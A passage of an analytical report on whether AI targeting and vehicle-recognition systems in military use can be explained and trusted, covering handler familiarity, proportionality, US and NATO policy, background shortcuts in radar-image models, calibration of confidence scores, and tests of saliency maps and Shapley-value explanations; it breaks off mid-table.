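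Commanders need reasons for a machine's recommendations, but current techniques may not be able to supply them. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to assess the first phase of its programme on explainable AI. She hoped that simulations would let operators see which cues a weapon had detected and how it responded to unfamiliar ones. She also suggested that designers could allow a weapon to fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. Both ideas depended on the research succeeding, and she acknowledged that explanations would not improve a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants. Many of the benefits she described would come before deployment, when a force decides which tasks to give the machine.

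### The argument for familiarity

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, agrees that explanations help at that earlier stage, and argues that they are useful mainly to engineers, who can study a failed test at length. A soldier in action has little time. A short explanation will leave out factors that mattered, while a full one may be too long to read and too technical to follow. Some explanations are also misleading. Wood also worries that a military force might come to believe that anyone with general training can operate any system that provides explanations, or might treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment.

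Wood's alternative comes from working dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but will usually predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows far more about dogs in general. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because there definitely is. He could describe them all to a stranger, but "faster and more frantic" is of little use to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff at his normal speed.

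Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, bases a proposal on the comparison. People who will work with an opaque system should join it during training, learn what data it uses, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, these handlers would decide whether using the system is lawful and bear responsibility for the outcome. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining.

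Wood draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people mean several things by trust. They may mean that someone is capable and reliable, or sincere and ethical. Passing tests under many conditions can show that an opaque system is capable and reliable. Wood adds that we also trust other people without being able to see into their minds.

The comparison with humans supports only part of his case, because a reviewer who can do without an account of the mechanism may still need to know the evidence. Nobody expects an intelligence analyst to describe the activity of their neurons, and expecting a commander to follow a model's parameters would be just as pointless. But a commander can ask the analyst, "How do you know?" The analyst might admit that a tarpaulin hid the load, which would give the commander something to check.

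Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and failures of cooperation, and thinks better communication between units would have prevented it. If he is right, a clear explanation of the software would not have been enough. That is a good reason not to rely on explanations alone, though reviewers may still need them.

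### Where the comparison with dogs breaks down

Wood acknowledges that a dog may make a mistake out of fear or frenzy, whereas software may fail because of bad training data, a programming error or enemy interference. A dog's mistake is usually isolated, but a software error may point to a wider fault, and a network can spread it to many units at once. He concludes that networked systems need an even closer tie to their handlers than dogs do.

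Familiarity may also fail to carry over from one theatre to another. Wood expects good handlers to know that they cannot be sure how a system will behave in a new environment. But they would first have to recognise that the environment had changed in a way that mattered. A handler might move from a district where about half of the software's flags are right to one where only 15% are right because fewer residents belong to the armed group, as in the earlier base-rate example. Individual flags would look the same as before, so the handler could not detect the change by instinct.

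A change in settings could cause the same problem without anyone moving. Wood's 2024 argument assumes that forces act in good faith and set their systems to favor missing a target over wrongly naming a civilian. If headquarters lowered the threshold for naming a target, as officials reportedly did in Gaza, a handler's experience under the old setting would no longer be a good guide.

Reviewers may get little reliable feedback on whether targeting software's recommendations are correct. Among working dogs, the closest comparison may be a dog that searches luggage for explosives, because it also signals the presence of something nobody can see. When the dog signals, someone opens the bag. During training, the handler can hide explosives in some bags to measure how often the dog misses them. After an air strike, by contrast, the building may be rubble and the enemy may still hold the ground.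 If the unit records the dead as fighters because the software had identified them as fighters, it will mistake the software's output for confirmation. When a reviewer rejects a recommendation, the unit may never find out whether the recommendation was correct.

Even accurate feedback takes a long time to accumulate. A system that is wrong one time in ten has about a one-in-eight chance of making no mistakes in 20 checked cases. A handler who had seen only those 20 cases could feel confident in a system that would, on average, make about 100 errors in the next 1,000 cases.

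Familiarity is therefore easiest to build in tests and exercises, where somebody knows the right answers. This makes Wood's proposal to involve handlers in training the most convincing part of his approach, but the proposal is difficult to apply to everyone who reviews a target. An imagery analyst who uses one detection model every day could become its handler, but a legal adviser who reads a paragraph that a language model has assembled from the output of three other programs could hardly become the handler of all four. The adviser would have to depend on the analyst's experience, and a warning such as "this model often mistakes pipe for missiles" would have to stay attached to the file.

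Wood accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows a system well, but warns that they could also dull the handler's instincts. He thinks only research on real teams of people and machines can settle the matter. His disagreement with Sullivan is therefore partly about what helps people notice a wrong output, which experiments can answer.

### Whether a machine can help judge proportionality

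Even if the trucks at the yard do carry missiles, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the planning software estimates that the bomb will kill four people in the nearest house, the commander has to judge whether those deaths would be excessive. Some legal scholars argue that no machine recommendation can support that judgement, however well the commander understands the machine.

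One reason is that civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so no formula can weigh one against the other. The advantage also depends on the wider plan. Destroying three missile transporters may matter a great deal the night before an offensive and very little a week later. Sullivan notes in the Lieber Institute article that Germany considers "abstract calculations" of military advantage impossible. A trained model has to treat each new case as resembling old ones, but the law requires a judgement about the particular attack by someone who can grasp what it means to take a life.

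A model would also need labelled examples to learn which attacks are proportionate, and the obvious labels are past commanders' decisions to approve or refuse attacks. The model would then predict what commanders tend to approve. If they had been too willing to accept civilian deaths, its recommendations would have the same bias, and its accuracy, measured against their decisions, could still be excellent.

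Salmanowitz reports the more optimistic view that operators could set acceptable levels of civilian harm in advance for particular military objectives, because commanders already use systematic methods to estimate that harm. This is reasonable as far as the estimate goes. Testers can compare many predictions of deaths with what happened, but they can compare a verdict that four deaths are "excessive" only with other people's verdicts. A reviewer can therefore use the estimate if they know its error rate and which kinds of civilians it tends to miss.

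Software can still offer other help. If a program found that commanders had refused nine out of ten similar attacks, this commander would have good reason to think again. But people may start treating such a figure as the legal answer. Human Rights Watch warns that the protection of civilians could gradually weaken in this way, as states accept probabilities in place of legal assessments.

### What official policies require

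Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood quotes a passage in which the department also expects relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, but points out that the directive does not explore how they should acquire it.

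According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to what they consider a flawed assumption, that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the decision. They would extend the directive and make a specific individual accountable for each engagement. They would also require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the system to keep a readable record of its reasoning. These measures would help investigators, though the record would help only if it reflected what actually produced the output. Careful review at each stage would not necessarily have saved the yard.

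Other American rules do apply to targeting software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented targeting program through the planning stage of the Pentagon's process for buying software. They checked whether the rules and guidance specified what the program's staff should write down and decide. As a comparison, they did the same for conventional flight-planning software, for which the existing rules were generally sufficient. The table gives their ratings for the targeting program.

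| Concern | Guidance | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partial | Records of origin, label quality and versions |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if staff find and use the supplementary AI guidance |
| Traceability | Partial | Which data, model and settings produced each release |
| Later changes | Partial | When a decline in performance requires retraining or new approval |
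| Human oversight | Partial | Which document or checkpoint must show that people can override the system |

A program office could therefore follow the core rules and still buy a system without the records that would reveal its assumptions. Lugo and Davis warn that after a wrong recommendation, the office might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a compromised model or a flaw in the code. One analyst made all the ratings, and the program was fictional, so the results show gaps in the rules but are not evidence of what real offices fail to do. They do suggest that American guidance is clearer about establishing a track record than about documenting where a recommendation comes from.

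International commitments have also become less specific about explanation. Sullivan reports that NATO's first AI strategy required applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The revised strategy recommits to the same principles but sets no goals for explainability. In a political declaration adopted in 2023, the United States and other countries promised transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but did not mention explainability. Sullivan suspects that the success of generative AI has encouraged developers to build first and explain later. He also points to a common belief, which he thinks may be false, that models perform better when they are harder to explain.

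Israel's defence, as Wolf summarises it, is that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without AI. If so, the opacity of a recommendation matters much less, provided that the staff use evidence that did not come from the software. The number of targets makes this difficult. The Lieber Institute article reports that Israeli officials credited another system, Habsora or "the Gospel", with raising the number of potential targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. At that rate, the system would produce over 700 times as many targets, and verifying each one as before would take proportionally more hours, unless much of the earlier work had gone into finding targets instead of checking them.

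### The call for a moratorium

The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In June 2026, following a General Assembly resolution, it convened broader informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. In its briefing for these talks, Human Rights Watch urged states to discuss how the duty to take precautions applies to AI and which uses to rule out entirely.

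The proposed moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI would last until states met several conditions. They would have to keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and require every system to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The second requirement combines Sullivan's demand for reasons with Wood's demand for proven performance. If Sullivan is right that some neural networks will remain unintelligible however much we learn about them, these conditions would permanently exclude them, even if they had excellent test results.

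A force that gave up a more accurate system would make more mistakes, which could kill civilians. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why people classifying targets with AI support must produce more false alarms than people working alone. Human Rights Watch replies, in effect, that nobody can count on greater accuracy yet, because militaries are putting systems into use before anyone can test them reliably and independently. The burden of proof should fall on the force that wants to use the system, since it is best placed to run the tests and can decide whether outsiders see the results.

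## Tests of recognition models: what they learned that nobody intended

A tester can find out what a recognition model relies on by changing part of an image and seeing whether the label changes. If the model still names the right tank after someone has erased it from the image, the model must be using something else. Researchers who ran tests like this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images, found that neural networks could identify military vehicles partly by the ground around them.

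### The ground around the vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Two American military research bodies released MSTAR, a dataset of these images, in the 1990s. In the standard test, networks learn ten vehicle types from 3,671 images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees. Researchers then test them on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees, and the best networks score about 99%. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR.

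In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole radar images, each showing a vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground. They then blacked out one area at a time in the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when they hid the vehicle, and to 33% when they hid the ground. The results varied between vehicles. With the ground hidden, the network recognised the ZSU, an anti-aircraft gun, 99% of the time, but the BTR-70, a personnel carrier, only 5% of the time. From the ground alone, it recognised the BTR-70 in 70% of cases.

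A black patch is unfamiliar to a network trained on whole images, so the patch may account for part of the fall. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) avoided this problem by training new networks on images that already had the patch. A network that saw only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge of the image still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Another network, which saw the vehicle and the ground closest to it without this outer ground, scored 98.5%.

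That still leaves open how much a network uses each area when it can see the whole image. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimates this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose the score for the correct label rises by 4 points if the network sees only the ground, 6 if it sees only the vehicle, and 12 if it sees both. The ground adds 4 points if it is shown first and 6 if it is shown after the vehicle, an average of 5. The vehicle adds 6 if it is shown first and 8 if it is shown second, an average of 7. The ground's share is 5 out of 12, or about 42%.

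Li and colleagues divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, and did the calculation for eight networks. The ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. These shares are estimates, because they depend partly on what the researchers put in place of a missing area. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), which applied these three methods to MSTAR, disputes the claim that networks classify the dataset's vehicles solely by the ground. The other experiments do not support that claim either, because the vehicle mattered in them too.

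### Why the ordinary test missed it

The problem came from how the military collected the images. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux explain in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) that the training and test images show the same vehicles in the same positions, so each vehicle has the same background in both. The sites were all flat grassland, but Li and colleagues note that the height, density and moisture of plants affect the radar echo. A model could therefore identify a vehicle from the grass around it.

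Li and colleagues also found that the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground differed between vehicle types, and followed a similar pattern in the training and test images. When they varied the brightness of the ground at random, the ground's share of the score fell, though the larger networks could still use its texture. The full explanation may never be known because, as Shaya points out, some details of the collection are not public.

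Ordinary test accuracy measures how well a model does on images it has not seen, so it can't expose a shortcut that works equally well on those images. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also gave the ground a larger share than any other network did, 50%. Another network scored 97.2% and gave the ground only 27%.

People tell a similar story about a network that the US Army trained to find tanks in photographs. In the story, the network seemed to work perfectly until somebody noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. In some versions, the network picked up on the time of day or the way the film was developed. Gwern thinks the story probably began when the computer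 scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference whether a network might have learned brightness instead of tanks. The MSTAR experiments are better evidence because other researchers can repeat them.

### Moving to a new place

Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. It contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and the vehicles are not always in the centre of the image. In one of its tests, networks are trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then have to identify vehicles in a factory area, a town and woodland. Shaya ran this test with three versions of the images. Random guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5% of the time.

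| What the network sees | Accuracy in training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The background was a good clue in the scenes the network had trained on but almost worthless in new ones. Hiding the outer background raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight points, so it had been misleading the network given the whole image. But most of the fall in accuracy remained, perhaps partly because the "vehicle" images still contained a lot of ground. Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle was 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the square lay outside the box. The vehicle's own radar image may also look different on new ground.

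These percentages do not translate into a rate of wrong strikes, because the networks had to choose among 40 types of car, bus, truck and special vehicle, and mistaking one car for another might not matter to a targeting officer. The size of the fall in accuracy matters more. Nobody had changed the model, yet an analyst who had learned to trust it on bare soil would have had little reason to do so in a town.

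In the invented case of the yard, if most of the missile transporters in the training images stood in walled compounds, the wall could have raised the score for "missile transporter". The box around each truck suggests that the label depends on what is inside it, so the imagery analyst could examine the truck closely and still miss the reason for the label.

### Changing the viewing angle

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate of its accuracy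 was 90%. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs.

The 90% was the program's confidence, not a measured accuracy. A later account in Military Times says the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test with a different sensor and viewing angle. The number of missiles also changed, so the published account doesn't show how much of the failure came from the angle. It also doesn't give the number of images the Air Force used.

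Shaya's experiments with ATRNet-STAR isolate the effect of angle more clearly. Shaya trained every network on 230 images of each vehicle type, taken at one or more downward viewing angles, and tested it at other angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy. A larger collection might, but Shaya did not test that.

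Gaps in the training data caused a more troubling error. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types seen from two angles and ten types seen from only one. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks recognised the ten types from the unfamiliar angle only 9% of the time. Networks trained without images of any vehicle from that angle did better, at 22%. Including some images made things worse because the networks used the angle as a clue to the vehicle type. Only the 30 types appeared from that angle in the training images, and the networks mislabelled 89.5% of the images of the other ten as one of the 30.

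An air force could easily have such a gap. It might have many images of missile transporters from above but only roadside photographs of trucks carrying pipe. A model trained on both could then label a pipe truck seen from above as a missile transporter. The reviewer would see the name of a known weapon, with no indication that the training data lacked overhead images of pipe trucks. Shaya describes errors like these as confident, but does not report the networks' confidence scores.

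Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. The system already has the angle of each new image, so it could compare that angle with the nearest training angle for every candidate vehicle type and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Unlike most of a model's assumptions, its reliance on nearby training angles would be easy to show on an approval screen.

The obvious remedy is more data, but photographs of an enemy's missiles are hard to get from every side, so developers sometimes train models on simulated images. These can introduce other assumptions. Camus and colleagues tested a set of training techniques that had reached 91% accuracy when the simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones. When the simulations used ordinary 3D models of vehicles from the internet, the same techniques reached 20%, although nothing had seemed wrong during training. A different combination of techniques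 raised accuracy to 75%.

### What the old Maven figures show

The accuracy figures available for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven platform, are now mainly of historical interest. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that, a week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. In 2024, Bloomberg published figures, repeated by the Kyiv Independent, showing that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60%, and closer to 30% in snow.

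The software was identifying different things when it scored 80% and 60%, so the difference does not mean that Maven got worse. The comparison between clear and snowy conditions is more useful, since it shows accuracy falling by half with a change in weather that any reviewer could see. But the report does not say whether the software was trained on snowy images or whether its confidence also fell in snow. A drop in confidence would have given analysts some warning.

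An "accuracy" of 60% is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software found 60 of every 100 tanks, or that 60 of every 100 objects it called tanks were tanks. Reviewers most need the second figure, because only that one shows how often the label is right.

### When a confidence score can be believed

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(the label is correct, given that the stated confidence is *p*) = *p*.

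To check this, testers group labels with similar confidence and compare each group's stated confidence with the share that turned out to be right. They can then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

average gap = sum over groups of (labels in group ÷ all labels) × |share correct − stated confidence|.

Suppose a model labels ten trucks in a summer test, five with a confidence of 0.8 and five with 0.6. In winter it labels ten more trucks with the same scores.

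| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct in summer | Correct in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In summer, the shares are 4/5 and 3/5, which match the stated confidence, so the average gap is zero. In winter, they are 2/5 and 1/5, so the gap is 0.4 for each group and on average. The reviewer sees the same confidence scores in both seasons. If the 90% that Simpson gave was the Air Force program's average confidence, its gap was about 0.65.

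Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to test a real system. A model that is right only 60% of the time would still get at least four out of five labels right about a third of the time, so a confidence of 0.8 could look justified. Even with perfect calibration, the reviewer would not know which labels are wrong, such as the three out of ten in the summer test.

A calibrated score can fail in a new place for two reasons, and only one, a change in the base rate, is easy to correct. Suppose half the trucks in a test set are missile transporters, and a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In a town where one truck in 100 is a transporter, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same image now gives odds of 9 to 99, so a label marked 0.9 is right about one time in 12. If headquarters knew the local base rate, it could correct the score with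 simple arithmetic, provided that transporters and ordinary trucks looked the same as they did in the test.

The second reason is that they may look different. A model that learned to associate bare soil with one vehicle will still raise that vehicle's score wherever bare soil appears, even if the association no longer holds. Snow can hide the features the model learned, and a new camera can change how they look. Correcting the score requires fresh, correctly labeled images from the new place. Like a handler's experience, those are hard to get in a war, especially for targets the force has already bombed.

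A calibration figure is therefore useful to a reviewer only if it comes with the place, season, sensor and approximate base rate of the data used to calculate it. A note on the approval screen that the model was calibrated on summer images from another country would be a better warning than a second decimal place in the score.

### Whether newer models rely less on shortcuts

Shaya found that a model trained on many radar images was better at using the background than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, though one might expect it to rely more on the vehicle. The radar model, SARATR-X, is a foundation model, meaning a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Its makers trained it on about 180,000 radar images. Both models scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network 73.3%. SARATR-X was also better at using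 the background in ATRNet-STAR.

Neither model performed well after the change of scene. On whole images from the new scenes, SARATR-X scored only 16.8%, below the other network's 22.8%. That ranking may depend on the training settings, since SARATR-X scored higher in the dataset's official tests. Shaya suggests that training on so much radar imagery may have made SARATR-X better at recognising terrain, but has not tested this explanation.

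Some shortcuts rely on features that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in ordinary photographs. They recompressed training photographs so that each category tended to have its own compression setting. As they strengthened this link, the model became worse at recognising the original test photographs but better at recognising test photographs with the same link. An ordinary test, in which the test photographs share the training set's link, would again have rewarded the shortcut.

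They also found weaker links of this kind in standard photograph collections, including one that developers use to train models on images and captions. A military collection could have the same problem if most pictures of enemy launchers came from one drone camera and most pictures of farm trucks from another. An analyst would not notice the problem by looking at the image. However, training on blurred, grey and recoloured copies greatly reduced the models' sensitivity to these traces.

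Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, are also prone to this problem, even though they can describe what they see. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that they may rely on the background even when the object in question is missing. The paper covers ordinary photographs, so it is weaker evidence about images taken from above.

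*Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025), a survey, judged the technology "far from meeting practical needs" for overhead imagery, though models have improved quickly since then. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) applies the approach to MSTAR to help radar analysts. A high score there could still reflect the background rather than the target, because the telltale ground is still in the images. In Shaya's early tests on MSTAR, two models that link images with text were much less accurate than networks trained for the task, but the tests did not measure reliance on the background.

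On this evidence, a model does not rely less on shortcuts just because it is newer or has seen more images. The choice of training images and how developers alter them seem to matter more. But the radar comparison covers only one foundation model, and a different training method might produce a better result.

### What outsiders cannot test

None of these experiments used a recognition model known to be in military service. Outsiders do not have access to those models or their training data. Military developers may have far more varied images, and may already have found and removed the shortcuts described here. Their models may also contain shortcuts that nobody has looked for. The public tests show that a model can score well and still contain a serious hidden assumption, but they do not show how common such assumptions are in models in military use.

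The tests also simplify the task. In most, a network only has to name the one vehicle in a small image. A working system has to find the vehicle first and may compare it with other intelligence. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Other sources might correct a wrong label, or they might lead a reviewer to accept it, as the old database entry did for the yard.

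Testers can erase the background of an image to see whether a model relies on it, but they will not find a shortcut based on image compression unless they think to test for one. If a model passes several such tests, that therefore rules out only the shortcuts somebody suspected.

A force that owns its training data could run the same checks. Shaya's background tests take only two extra training runs for each setting, and a buyer could require the results in a contract. A buyer without access to the data could photograph known vehicles in a new place, from a new angle and in a different season, and measure how much the model's accuracy and confidence fell. A commander reviewing a target file on a screen can't run either kind of test, and has to rely on someone having done so beforehand.

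## Tests of explanation methods for images and scores

The commander looking at the yard can't erase the wall from the image to test whether the label "missile transporter" depends on it. An explanation method, which gives some account of why a model produced an output, seems to offer a substitute, but it helps only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly identifies what produced the output. A reviewer can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, so researchers have tested these methods on models that they built to work in a known way or deliberately damaged, and compared the explanations with how the models actually work.

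### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to a label. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the label's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM works from the network's last image-processing layer, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the score back to the pixels.

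All of these methods show which parts of the image the score is sensitive to, but not what the network does with them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". If an approval screen highlighted a truck as the reason for "missile transporter", the map for "farm truck" might highlight the same truck, and the reviewer would probably never see that second map.

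Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A faithful map should change a great deal as this learning is erased. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, however many layers the researchers randomised.

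In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. With integrated gradients, many contributions changed sign, but the digit's shape stayed visible, so an analyst judging by eye could have taken the map for a genuine one. The maps that failed the test resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training.

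Later work has revised parts of this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images, and that guided backpropagation passed when a picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that some measures of similarity stay deceptively high after randomisation, so the choice of measure may partly explain a few of the original failures.

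*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the same test to a network that identifies crop diseases, using 40 images from four apple categories. When the researchers randomised only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking of pixels had not changed. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially only after the researchers randomised earlier layers too. Much of what SmoothGrad highlighted therefore came from the structure of the image, regardless of what the network had learned about disease.

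A force could run this check before putting any map on an approval screen, and drop any method that fails. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the network and still be useless for the task.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The imagery analyst needs an explanation map that can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known shortcuts to see whether explanations would expose them. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one category of training images, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the added feature if putting it in other images made the model switch their label to that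 category more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used models that switched less than 10% of the time.

The maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they were unreliable for the blur, which has no obvious outline. The researchers concluded that the maps gave no sign of the problem on images without the tag. A reviewer might therefore check a model on trucks in open fields, see sensible maps, and learn nothing about what it does with walls.

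The maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. In a task on dog breeds, the researchers measured how closely each map matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. Plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that did not, so no one could have told the two models apart by these scores.

They also tested concept activation, which measures how far a label depends on a concept that the tester defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the tester checked for them, with fewer false alarms, but missed the blur. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations led people who had not been warned about the cues to reject the faulty models conclusively. These 2022 results cast doubt on what Rudin wrote about explanations in 2018. A neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in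 hospital X-ray images, and Rudin wrote that an interpretable model, or even an explanation, would have ensured that somebody noticed.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why maps highlight things that a model ignores. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. The second had it on half of each animal's photographs, so it carried no information, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their score on a standard measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

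Five attribution methods then gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average part of the image for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been a clue or noise in training explained at most 3%. When the researchers reversed the numbers that encode brightness, which leaves the picture itself unchanged, some methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

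Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which did well in the randomisation tests, and they used images of pets, so their results may not apply to trucks. For the five methods they did test, though, the results are more worrying than those of 2018, because these networks were properly trained and the maps still mostly followed brightness and contrast. A map might highlight a pale concrete wall around the yard whether or not the model relied on it.

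Other researchers have had more success. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon disputed the conclusion about unsuspected cues, arguing that some explanations may reveal them. *Hide and Seek* (2026) assigns importance to whole concepts instead of pixels. As a planted shortcut grew stronger, the importance assigned to the real concepts fell roughly in step with the model's reliance on them, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 in two photograph collections. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looked for patterns that recur across many explanations. It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that sound-recognition models had learned, described the fourth too vaguely, and raised no false alarms.

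Explanations can also help to repair a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of removing shortcuts from image models when data is scarce. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those without them, and the most consistent one retrained the model on altered images. A tool that groups saliency maps so that people can spot an odd strategy worked poorly when the features were complex or counterexamples were very rare.

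In each of these successes, a developer had many images, time to study them and permission to retrain the model, whereas the commander has one image and can only approve or reject the recommendation.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

When a score comes from a list of facts about a person, developers often explain it with the Shapley value, which the radar experiments used to divide a score between the vehicle and the ground. If a model has *n* inputs, input *i* receives

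φᵢ = sum over every group S that excludes *i* of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with *i* added) − v(S) ].

Here v(S) is the score the model would give on average if it had only the inputs in group S, and |S| is the number of inputs in that group. The first bracket is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The second is the change in v when *i* joins the group. The results for all the inputs add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the sum over groups.

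*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that the answer depends heavily on how v fills in the missing inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, draws them from a background dataset. Suppose a system adds half a point for each call to a suspected member of an armed group, and a man has made six such calls. For a simple weighted sum, SHAP subtracts the background average from his value and multiplies the result by the weight. If the background is all residents, who average two calls, his calls receive +2. If it is people already under suspicion, who average ten, his calls receive −2. A reviewer who saw −2 might think the calls counted in the man's favour, when each one had raised his score. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that even repeated runs with different background samples can give different explanations of the same case.

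Overlapping inputs cause a deeper problem. Suppose two databases copy the same number from a call log, so inputs *a* and *b* always have the same value. One supplier's model computes the score as 2*a* and another's as *a* + *b*. The background average of each input is 1, and this man's value is 3 for both.

| Model | Score | Average score | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a* | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
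| *a* + *b* | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

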